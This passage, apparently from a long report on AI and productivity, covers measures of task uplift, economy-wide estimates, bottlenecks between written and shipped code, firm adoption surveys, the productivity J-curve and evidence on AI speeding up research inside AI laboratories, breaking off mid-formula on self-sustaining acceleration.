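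The gain in value depends on how much the extra pull requests are worth without extra documents. METR uses the formula value = √(documents × pull requests), under which she does best by splitting her time equally in both cases. Value then rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, an increase of 41%.

The rise in value has to fall between the other two figures because she chooses freely. With AI, she could finish her old tasks in six hours and use the other two to produce 33% more of everything. Any other mix she prefers must be worth at least that much. Without AI, she could have produced two thirds of the new mix in eight hours. She chose the old mix instead, so it was worth at least two thirds as much as the new one, and value can't have risen by more than 50%.

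In a more extreme example, AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one. The engineer's daily output goes from four documents and 0.8 pull requests to four of each, and the three measures differ by much more.

| Measure | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | +33% | +67% |
| Uplift in value | +41% | +124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | +50% | +200% |

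In the second case, she could truthfully report that AI lets her do her current work three times as fast, although the value of that work has only slightly more than doubled. The technical workers METR surveyed also reported larger gains in speed than in value.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, state the assumptions behind the ordering. They assume that a person has a fixed amount of time and spends it to maximize something, such as profit, and that the person knows how much AI speeds up each task. They also assume that AI makes no task slower, that doing more of any task adds value, and that doing twice as much of everything doubles the value. METR warns that the order can reverse if people misjudge the speedup, or if they use AI now mainly to get better at using it later. The assumption that people know the speedup is doubtful, because the developers in METR's 2025 trial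 misjudged it.

Time savings overstate value most for what Cunningham and Whitfill call "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them easy. One of the two began building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt, cutting months of work to minutes. But he had built almost no such apps before, even after earlier tools had reduced the effort, which suggests that they were not worth much to him.

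### From task savings to the whole economy

To add up savings across an economy, forecasters often use Hulten's theorem, which weights the saving on each task by the task's share of the economy. If a task accounts for 2% of all costs and becomes 10% cheaper, productivity rises by about 0.2%. The theorem holds for small changes. For large ones, a common version is

gain ≈ sum over tasks of *s* × ln(time without AI / time with AI),

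where *s* is the task's share. This version assumes that each task keeps its share as it gets cheaper, so people respond to a lower cost by doing proportionally more of it.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a form of the theorem with two main inputs: the fraction of tasks that AI affects and the average cost saving on those tasks. He takes both from existing studies. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical reply to the 2024 version, gives his forecast as about 0.06% a year of extra growth in total factor productivity. This growth is the part of output growth that more labor and capital don't explain.

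Tamkin and McCrory reached a far higher figure in Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). They had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken 1.4 hours on average without AI, and AI cut that by about 80%. According to METR, the tasks for which people regularly use Claude make up about 11% of US work when weighted by wages. An 80% saving makes a task five times as fast, so the formula gives 0.11 × ln 5, or nearly 18%. Spread over ten years, that is labor productivity growth of 1.8% a year. Multiplying by labor's share of income, 0.64, gives total factor productivity growth of about 1.1% a year, roughly eighteen times Acemoglu's forecast.

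The size of the saving probably explains most of the difference. Developers in the field experiments at three companies completed 26% more tasks with AI. If Tamkin and McCrory's calculation used that gain, ln 1.26 (0.23) would replace ln 5 (1.61), and the result would fall to about 0.16% a year. This is still more than twice Acemoglu's forecast, and the rest of the gap would have to come mainly from the share of tasks that each calculation counts.

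Tamkin and McCrory took the shares from work as it was before AI, so METR would normally expect their result to be too low, like an uplift on old tasks. But METR thinks the result is probably too high because of how they grouped tasks. They matched conversations to O*NET, a US government database whose entries each cover many different pieces of work. Suppose translators spend ten hours a week on what O*NET treats as one task, with one hour on short paragraphs and nine on contracts. AI makes the paragraphs five times as fast but doesn't help with the contracts. On their old work, the translators save 48 minutes, or 8%. But if the conversations with Claude are all about paragraphs, the method applies an 80% saving to all ten hours. The translators might also take on many more paragraphs and still spend ten hours on the task, in which case the time spent wouldn't reveal the error.

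METR adds that people are more likely to use Claude where they expect it to help most. Anthropic points out that the conversations don't include time people spend checking or improving the answers afterwards. It tested Claude's estimates of task length on 1,000 software tasks with recorded times. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the real times, not much worse than the 0.50 for estimates by the developers, who knew the code. But the forecast depends on estimates of time saved, which this test didn't check. Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*, a vendor's summary, reports that Anthropic later lowered the 1.8% to about 1.0% after allowing for how often the model fails.

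Some of the assumptions could make the estimate too low instead. Tamkin and McCrory assume AI models stay at their 2025 level for the whole decade, and they count no gain on tasks missing from their sample. But they also assume the whole economy adopts AI, and they present the 1.8% as an exercise, not a prediction.

### When the rest of the job takes as long as before

As Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, points out, a developer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for reviews, attend meetings and coordinate with colleagues. If *s* is the share of working time that AI speeds up and β is the factor by which it does so, then the speed-up of the whole job is

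1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/β).

Suppose a project at the payroll firm takes 40 hours, half of them spent writing code. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 20 + 2 = 22 hours, which is about 1.8 times as fast overall. If a later model makes the coding a hundred times as fast, the project still takes 20.2 hours, just under twice as fast as it was without AI. The further tenfold improvement in coding saves only 1.8 hours. The firm would save far more by halving the other 20 hours, which would cut the project from 22 hours to 12.

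The formula gives the uplift on old tasks, assuming that every project needs coding and other work in the same proportions as before. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) treats this uplift as the lower limit for someone who uses their time well. At the upper limit, one task can fully replace another, so people spend all their time on what AI does fastest and output rises by the full factor β. The elasticity of substitution determines where a job falls between these limits. At 0 the proportions are fixed, at 1 people keep spending the same share of their time on each task, and above 1 they shift time towards the faster one.

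Cunningham calculates how much output increases when AI speeds up a task fivefold and that task takes up 10% of working time. The result depends heavily on whether the 10% is the task's share of people's time before they had AI or after.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10% of time before AI | 10% of time after AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | +8.7% | +40% |
| 0.5 | +12% | +26.2% |
| 1 (Hulten's theorem) | +17.5% | +17.5% |
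| 2 | +40% | +8.7% |
| No limit (perfect substitutes) | +400% | Not possible |

The columns run in opposite directions because a task's share of time changes. With an elasticity of 2, people move time towards the faster task. A task that takes 10% of their time now took only about 2% before the speedup, so speeding it up added little value. Someone who surveys workers already using AI and applies the larger figure would overestimate the gain more than fourfold.

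Cunningham suspects that most of his own use of AI is of this kind. He might spend five minutes a day having ChatGPT prepare literature reviews that would otherwise take him eight hours. Counting those eight hours as work done would suggest that he does 16 hours' work in an eight-hour day, but he would never have spent them on the reviews. He compares this to a machine that turns lead into gold. People would buy gold versions of many things they used to buy in steel or bronze, and valuing those purchases at the old price of gold would make them look far richer than they were.

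### From written code to software that people use

Forecasts differ greatly depending on whether real work is closer to fixed proportions or easy substitution. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tested this on more than 100,000 developers who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Commits, the sets of changes that developers save as they work, rose by about 180% with all the tools combined. The number of projects rose by 50%, and releases, the finished versions that others can use, rose by only 30%.

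Separate results for two kinds of coding tool show that the gain from faster tasks shrinks before it reaches the value of the output. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, while the agents in this table edit files under the developer's supervision.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
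| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Comparing the 180% rise in commits with the 30% rise in releases somewhat exaggerates the loss. The commit figure includes agents that work without supervision, but the release figure leaves them out because they can't publish releases. Without them, commits rose by about 140%. Developers also chose when to adopt AI, perhaps when they were about to be busy. Those who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software that doesn't use AI, still had 23% more commits several months later. Even if busy periods explain an increase of that size, most of the increase with agents remains.

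Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. If the previous stage produces *A* times as much and the effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

(θ*A*^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ).

Here θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output, and ρ depends on how well that output can replace human effort. The autocomplete results fit best with θ at about 0.75 and an elasticity of substitution of about 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3, close to fixed proportions. Over the five steps from lines of code to releases, the formula gives about 9% more releases when code roughly triples, as it did with autocomplete. An unlimited supply of code would also give about 9%. If the model is right, further progress in writing code alone would bring almost no benefit to the people waiting for the software.

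Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that their model is highly stylized. It holds human effort at each later stage fixed, but developers who spend less time on code could spend more on testing and releases. More of the gain from faster coding would then reach the final output.

Software that nobody uses adds little value even after its release. Before agents spread, Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month. In April 2026 it gained about 100,000. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months, a stand-in for use, did not increase. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Many of the extra apps could be poor, or people could be slow to find the good ones, and the data can't separate these explanations. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own use or sell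 to other businesses, as the payroll firm does.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a company that sells to businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and output per person approached that target in the tenth month. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept growing with use. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase, and smaller pull requests don't explain it, because the added ones were larger than before.

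AI may not have caused all of the doubling, because developers decided when to start using it and how much. With strict controls for changes that affected the whole company in the same month, the gain was about 1.5-fold. The company was also an unusually favorable case because it set no limits on spending for AI tools. Even there, most of the gain came in newer projects, with hardly any in older code like the payroll firm's.

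Code review did not keep up. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, automated reviews soon covered more pull requests than human reviews did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that the company later had to undo stayed flat, as did the number of later fixes, which is some evidence that lighter review did little harm, though faults that make code harder to change might take years to show. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure value. In METR's first example, the engineer's pull requests doubled while the value of her work rose by 41%.

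### New products and fully automated jobs

The low forecasts depend on people continuing to do roughly the same kinds of work in the same way. Anthropic notes that its method leaves out AI's effect on scientific research and on how firms organize themselves, and that the largest gains from electricity and computing came from reorganizing production. Narayanan uses that history to argue that the transformation will be slow, but it is equally a reason to expect it to be large. A payroll firm that can build software at a tenth of the cost might serve small shops that could never afford its services before. Cadillac tasks can also be worth more than they seem. If someone didn't build an app before AI, it was probably worth little to them, but it could still be useful to thousands of other people.

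If AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and people do the rest, the job becomes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. That is 2 times at 50%, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. Most of the gain comes from automating the last part of the work, so small gains while people still do half of it are not evidence against large gains later. The limit in Demirer and colleagues' model also disappears for any stage that no longer needs human effort.

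There are signs that AI is moving into the later stages. The supervised agents raised pull requests by much more than the model predicts for a tool that only writes code, and raised releases by twice as much as autocomplete did. Among developers who adopted Claude Code soon after its launch, the increase in commits grew sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Firms can also move people to the stages that hold up the rest, as Demirer recommends in Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*. For these reasons, he and his colleagues think the gap between code written and software released may narrow.

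But even when a firm fully automates one stage of its work, something else can still limit output, including something outside the firm. Customers have only so much time to try new software, and building it faster with AI doesn't give them more. If the extra apps are valuable and people just need time to discover them, total use should eventually rise with the number of apps. It had not done so by early 2026, about a year after coding agents came into wide use.

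## Adoption by firms and the productivity statistics

Demirer and colleagues counted commits and releases by developers who had already chosen to use AI. AI's effect on national output also depends on how many other firms adopt it, how much of their work they do with it, and how far they reorganize around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these changes to take decades, even if models keep improving quickly.

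### Why diffusion is slower than invention

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call progress in AI methods "invention" and progress in applications "innovation". They distinguish both from adoption, which is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and from diffusion, which may also require changes to laws and social norms. An AI company can release a better model to millions of people in a day, but those people still need time to change their habits and learn what the model gets wrong.

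Developers improve a product partly by finding out how it fails in use, and they have to do this slowly where failures are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, and none used transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor consider safety a major reason, because complex models are harder to test for every situation in which they may be used. But simple methods may also survive because they work about as well, so these cases are stronger evidence that adoption lags far behind invention than that safety is the reason.

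Other obstacles slow adoption even where mistakes are not dangerous. Suppose the payroll firm wants an agent to answer customers' questions about their payslips. The agent needs salary records, which privacy rules may prevent the firm from sharing with an AI company. It also needs information about exceptions that experienced staff never wrote down. The firm has to check the supplier's security and negotiate a contract, and a better model may come out before it finishes. If the agent gives a customer wrong tax advice, the firm is liable, so it may require a person to approve every answer, which reduces the time saved. Support staff need training to recognize wrong answers. To gain much more, the firm would have to redesign the work, for example by having the agent correct payslips before customers notice a mistake.

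Some survey evidence supports these frictions, though little of it covers procurement. In a survey of executives described in PYMNTS's *Apollo Says AI Has Shown ‘Zero’ Payoff Outside Tech* (2026), 78% would let agents read company systems but not act on them, 18% would let them act with a person's approval, and 2% would let them do routine work on their own. Caution about liability would explain these answers. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 graduates of its training program for small businesses. It found that 77% of these owners wanted more training and resources, and that only 18% of those who used AI had fully integrated it into their core operations. According to the New York Fed, most firms that retrain workers for AI are helping them do their current jobs better, not preparing them for new roles.

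### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David analyzed in 1990. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. Replacing the engine with a large electric motor saved little. Factories gained much more once each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Owners also had to find new ways to supervise, hire and train workers, which they did by experimenting.

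Such reorganization can temporarily make productivity look worse than it is. Economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Firms that adopt a new technology spend time on training, new procedures and software for their own use. Statisticians count these hours but miss much of the value created, because firms don't sell the results.

Suppose the payroll firm's ten developers produce software worth $2 million a year. One year, two of them stop working on the product to write the missing tests and record the tax rules. This is a useful investment, but it isn't counted as output, so measured output falls to $1.6 million although everyone works as hard as before. The next year all ten work on the product, and the tests make them 25% more productive, so output rises to $2.5 million. Measured productivity falls by 20% in the first year and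 rises by 56% in the second, which overstates the 25% gain from the tests.

For a whole economy, let *u* be the share of output that consists of such uncounted investment. Then

measured productivity = (1 − *u*) × true productivity.

If *u* rises from 1% to 2% over a year, measured productivity growth is about one percentage point too low. If *u* then stays at 2%, growth is no longer understated, though the measured level of productivity remains too low. The J-curve can therefore explain weak growth only while firms are rapidly increasing their investment in reorganization. An analysis published in Mint in early 2026 argues that this reorganization has barely begun. If so, the J-curve explains little of the weak effect so far, and the dip may still lie ahead. Failed AI projects would also lower measured productivity, so a dip alone would not show that gains will follow.

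### How many firms and workers use AI

Surveys give widely different adoption rates, mostly because they measure different things. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. Until autumn 2025, it asked whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services", which left out many uses in marketing, accounting and administration. In November 2025, it changed the question to cover any business function. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the measured share of firms using AI then rose from about 10% to 17%, and that several papers had taken the earlier figures as evidence of slow diffusion.

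Even the new question may miss some AI use. A European survey that lists eight AI technologies finds about five times as many firms using AI for any purpose as for production. If the same ratio held in the United States, about 34% of firms would have been using AI in early 2025, but the new US question found only half that share several months later.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census survey with a survey of workers and one of executives. The table adds newer Census figures from CRE Daily's *AI Adoption Slows, Concentrates in US Knowledge Sectors* and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. It also includes an estimate by Census researchers in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that gives more weight to firms with more employees, and payment data on businesses that use the financial company Ramp, from the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses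 are using AI technology?* (2026).

| What the figure counts | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | December 2025 | 18% | Allen |
| The same | July 2026 | 22% | CRE Daily |
| The same | September 21 to October 4, 2026 | 25% | Kent Applied |
| The same, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
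| US workers who use generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| US workers who used it at work every day in the past week | November 2025 | 12% | Allen |
| US workers whose firm uses AI, according to its executives | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |
| Businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI | September 2026 | Over 50% | St. Louis Fed |

Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers, and they use AI the most. Weighting the Census answers by employment therefore raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap with the executives' 78%. Allen thinks firm size accounts for much of the gap, but the rest must come from other differences, such as the wording of the questions and who answers them. Allen suggests that executives may feel pressure to report AI use. The Census figures have a weakness too, because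 only about 10% of businesses responded to the survey during the period when it included detailed questions about AI.

Most adopters use AI for a small part of their work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in one to three business functions, and that 66% used it only to help with tasks, without replacing any or creating new ones. According to Mint, generative AI was involved in 5.7% of all US working hours in mid-2025, up from 4.1% in late 2024.

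Adoption has risen about as fast as firms said it would. Around the end of 2025, firms expected that 22% of them would be using AI within six months, and the July figure was 21.7%. Many groups still fell short of their own forecasts, including firms in 28 of the 48 states with data. At the past year's pace of about eight percentage points, half of US firms would use AI by late 2029. That is faster than "decades" suggests, but the Census Bureau counts a firm that drafts one advertisement with a chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI.

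Large firms are further along in adopting AI. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms of all sizes reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%.

### What executives report

According to the NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues estimated that AI had raised productivity by an average of 0.29% over three years. Since 89% of them saw no effect, the average among the rest was about 2.6%, if both figures weight firms in the same way. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) reports that 60% of firms also expected no effect over the next three years, so the average forecast of 1.4% comes from a minority that expected much larger gains. US executives expected 2.3%, while US employees expected 0.9%.

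*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) analyzes another survey, of nearly 750 executives, more than half of whose firms had invested in AI. On average, they credited AI with a productivity gain of 1.8% in 2025 and expected 3.0% in 2026, according to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*. The 2025 figure is about six times the gain in the NBER survey, which covered three years. The samples and questions differ, but in both surveys executives had to guess how their firms would have done without AI.

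A firm can easily miss a small gain from AI. In the earlier example, AI saved the payroll firm 3.3% of its developers' time. If developers are a quarter of its staff, that is 0.8% of the firm's labor. Winning or losing one large customer could change sales per employee by more than that, so the firm's chief executive could honestly report no effect. The Decoder's *Apollo economist warns AI profit gains* adds that firms without clear measures of knowledge work can't act on employees' gains, which then get absorbed into daily operations.

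### Why national statistics can hide a moderate effect

US output per hour grew at an annual rate of about 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, but many things other than AI affect that figure. Mint lists several that applied in 2025. Tighter immigration policy and fewer temporary jobs took many workers out of low-productivity jobs, which raises average productivity even if no individual worker becomes more productive. Spending on data centers also raised output. A Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimate that excluded the effect of investment found underlying productivity gains close to zero.

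Mint also estimates what AI could have contributed, by combining the growth in working hours that involve generative AI with the gain in efficiency during those hours. The share of hours rose by 1.6 percentage points, and a review of studies in real workplaces found average gains of 15% to 30%. Multiplying them gives

1.6 × 0.15 ≈ 0.24 and 1.6 × 0.30 ≈ 0.48,

close to Mint's estimate of 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points of annual productivity growth. Mint considers this almost certainly too high, because it assumes that people use all the time they save productively. On the other hand, the data on hours stop in mid-2025, before most of the agents that firms now use.

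An effect of that size would be very hard to detect. Suppose productivity growth varies from year to year for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The average over *n* years has a standard error of 1.5/√*n*. For an extra 0.4 points a year to be twice the standard error, √*n* has to be 7.5, so economists would need about 56 years of data. For an extra 2 points a year, they would need just over two years. National figures can therefore provide evidence against a sudden and very large effect, but economists can't use them to distinguish a modest effect from none.

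In October 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the asset manager Apollo, claimed that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". According to PYMNTS, he based this on revenue per worker, which was rising at the seven largest technology companies but flat at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. The Indian Express' *‘Zero financial payoff outside tech’* adds that profit margins at the 493 also appeared flat.

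Given these figures, companies other than big technology companies are unlikely to have seen a large gain in profits so far. The figures don't rule out an effect from AI, because something else could have lowered revenue per worker while AI raised it. Competition can also force firms to pass savings on to customers as lower prices, so customers benefit while revenue and margins stay flat. Slok expects that new procedures and privacy requirements could delay gains in regulated industries for years.

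### The case for faster diffusion

Factory owners had to install wiring and motors before they could use electricity, whereas AI reaches firms through computers and software they already have. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that, of the small-business owners in Goldman Sachs' survey who used AI, 54% used features built into existing software and 73% used free tools or spent less than $100 a month. This is good evidence that starting to use AI is cheap, at least for owners who have been through a business training program. But few of the same owners had fully integrated AI, so easy access has not yet removed the later obstacles to integration.

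Consumers have also taken up AI quickly. OpenAI says 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. In the United States, 40% of adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and that most people used AI only occasionally. By their figures, generative AI was involved in 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours in August 2024.

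*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to their essay, argues that AI is better compared to smartphones, search engines and social media, which spread within years, than to personal computers. It also objects that surveys of adults miss the heaviest users and the AI that companies build into their own systems. Revenue figures give some support to the second objection. Anthropic's revenue run rate grew more than fivefold between December 2025 and May 2026, while the share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20%, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Firms already using AI must have been spending much more on it, or switching to Anthropic from rivals. However, Slok thinks heavy spending on AI is confined to a small part of the economy, which would limit its effect on national output.

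The most important disagreement is over whether AI can reduce the frictions themselves. An agent could write the payroll firm's missing tests, extract unwritten tax rules from years of emails and connect old programs to new ones. The firm would then need far less of the investment that produces the J-curve. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the main barriers lie outside AI systems, so better models won't remove them. They point out that OpenAI sends engineers to help customers such as the farm-machinery maker John Deere use its models. They also say that a new capability breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, which means that benchmark scores can't settle the question.

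Evidence about what firms allow agents to do is more relevant, and it supports both sides. In the surveys PYMNTS describes, the share of executives who would deny agents all access to company systems fell from 67% in 2025 to 2% in 2026. Such a fast change in attitudes is hard to reconcile with the idea that institutions always need decades to adapt. But in 2026 most of these executives would allow agents only to read company systems, and an agent with read-only access can't reorganize the work done with those systems.

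## AI research inside the laboratories

Forecasters who expect fast change respond to the evidence on slow adoption by arguing that AI's first large effect need not depend on adoption by hospitals, banks or payroll firms, because AI companies can immediately use their own models to build better ones. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought Research considers what would happen if AI could do research as well as a top human scientist. A company could run thousands or millions of copies, whereas he thinks the people behind today's biggest innovations may number only in the double digits. Each generation of models could then help design the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

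For AI to keep accelerating its own development, it has to do the parts of research that slow down the rest. Better algorithms also have to produce models that are better at research, and these gains have to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, *AI 2027* assumes that very strong coding agents will become research agents with a better understanding of experiments.

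AI laboratories can use their own models without waiting for outsiders to adopt them. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026, its median researcher (ranked by use of agents) used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices it charges other developers. Its research organization ran 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor. By contrast, the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Benchmarks also probably resemble AI research more closely than they resemble other work, since most benchmark tasks involve programming and so does much of AI research.

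Other objections still apply. People have to review what the agents produce, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Researchers may use agents for work they would otherwise have skipped. Every experiment needs computing power and someone with the judgment to choose it. Even outside adoption matters when a company wants more chips, because customers, or investors who expect customers, have to provide the money.

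### What the companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and offers internal evidence instead. It reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That increase is weak evidence about the pace of research, because in Demirer and colleagues' data, a similar increase among users of supervised agents came with only 20% more releases.

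In September, Anthropic added an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses an Epoch AI scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, AI "leads": it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI may do large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at level 5. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from Slack messages and other work records.

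The index measures how closely people supervise the work, not how fast research moves. If the 26% took no human time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. A larger gain would have to come from the work that people and AI do together. The index can also rise faster than Claude's usefulness, because a task counts in full as soon as it passes from level 3 to level 4.

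OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. An intervention may take only a minute, so an agent that needs one can still save a lot of time. Naam interprets OpenAI's data as showing far slower progress than forecast.

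Some of OpenAI's evidence goes beyond coding. Several teams held office hours for researchers with technical problems. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

Other figures suggest that computing power limits the research. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra for security reasons. Over the following week, researchers' use of chips for models of that class fell by 59.2%, but their use for other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop. The researchers apparently had other experiments waiting for chips. If so, more agents without more chips would not get many more experiments done.

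Both companies describe a smaller effect on research as a whole than on individual tasks. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of coding and experiments. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that the model isn't close to substituting for the company's research staff and doesn't cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic believed AI had significantly sped up its research, but had not yet doubled its speed.

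Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain in April. If AI made two thirds of the research process four times as fast and left the rest unchanged, research as a whole would be twice as fast. The two claims are therefore compatible if AI speeds up less than two thirds of the process. The staff may also have overestimated their gains. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also criticizes Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

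The companies choose what to measure, and evidence of rapid progress can attract investors. But Kahn reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary industry slowdown when the company published its figures, so at least some of the people who report the acceleration also worry about it.

### Evidence from code and research papers

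Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in the public records of engineers who build Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For each change that 41 core contributors merged, three language models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to write it without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate for each change and calculated each contributor's daily total. In the second quarter of 2026, the total was at least 24 hours on 8% of contributors' working days, up from 2% a year earlier.

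If the estimates are right, the engineers must have had help on those days. But Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. Longer changes also aren't necessarily more valuable. The estimates are rough, too. For the median change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest.

The share of extremely productive days can rise much faster than typical output. Between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of days with at least 24 hours' worth of unassisted work rose from 0.7% to 8.2%, and the share with at least 12 hours' worth rose from 7.1% to 25.1%. If the daily totals follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the median rose from about 4 hours to 6, and the average from about 5.5 to 10. Output per working day may therefore have less than doubled,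 even counting work that nobody would have done without AI.

Research involves more than writing code. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the results as if reviewing them for the conference.

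The agents did all the engineering the research required. They debugged rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although nine of 11 collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both agents began with reasonable ideas but abandoned the ambitious ones after small, unconvincing tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers found many of the flaws the human reviewers later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. They left more than half of their model budgets unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent its whole budget in just over two days but otherwise failed in much the same way.

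Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them, and they had answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The scores were low enough that bias probably doesn't explain the rejections. Stronger models might do better, though, and the test excluded Fable 5 because Anthropic limits its use for AI research.

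It is also unclear how much progress at AI companies depends on open-ended research. Much of that progress may come from improving things a program can measure, such as training speed, and agents have already beaten people at some tasks of that kind. There is also some evidence that models' research judgment is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025.

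### When AI progress would keep accelerating

Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress speeds up even when the number of researchers, the computing power for training and other outside inputs stay constant. Full automation of research doesn't guarantee this, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Their condition is

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1.

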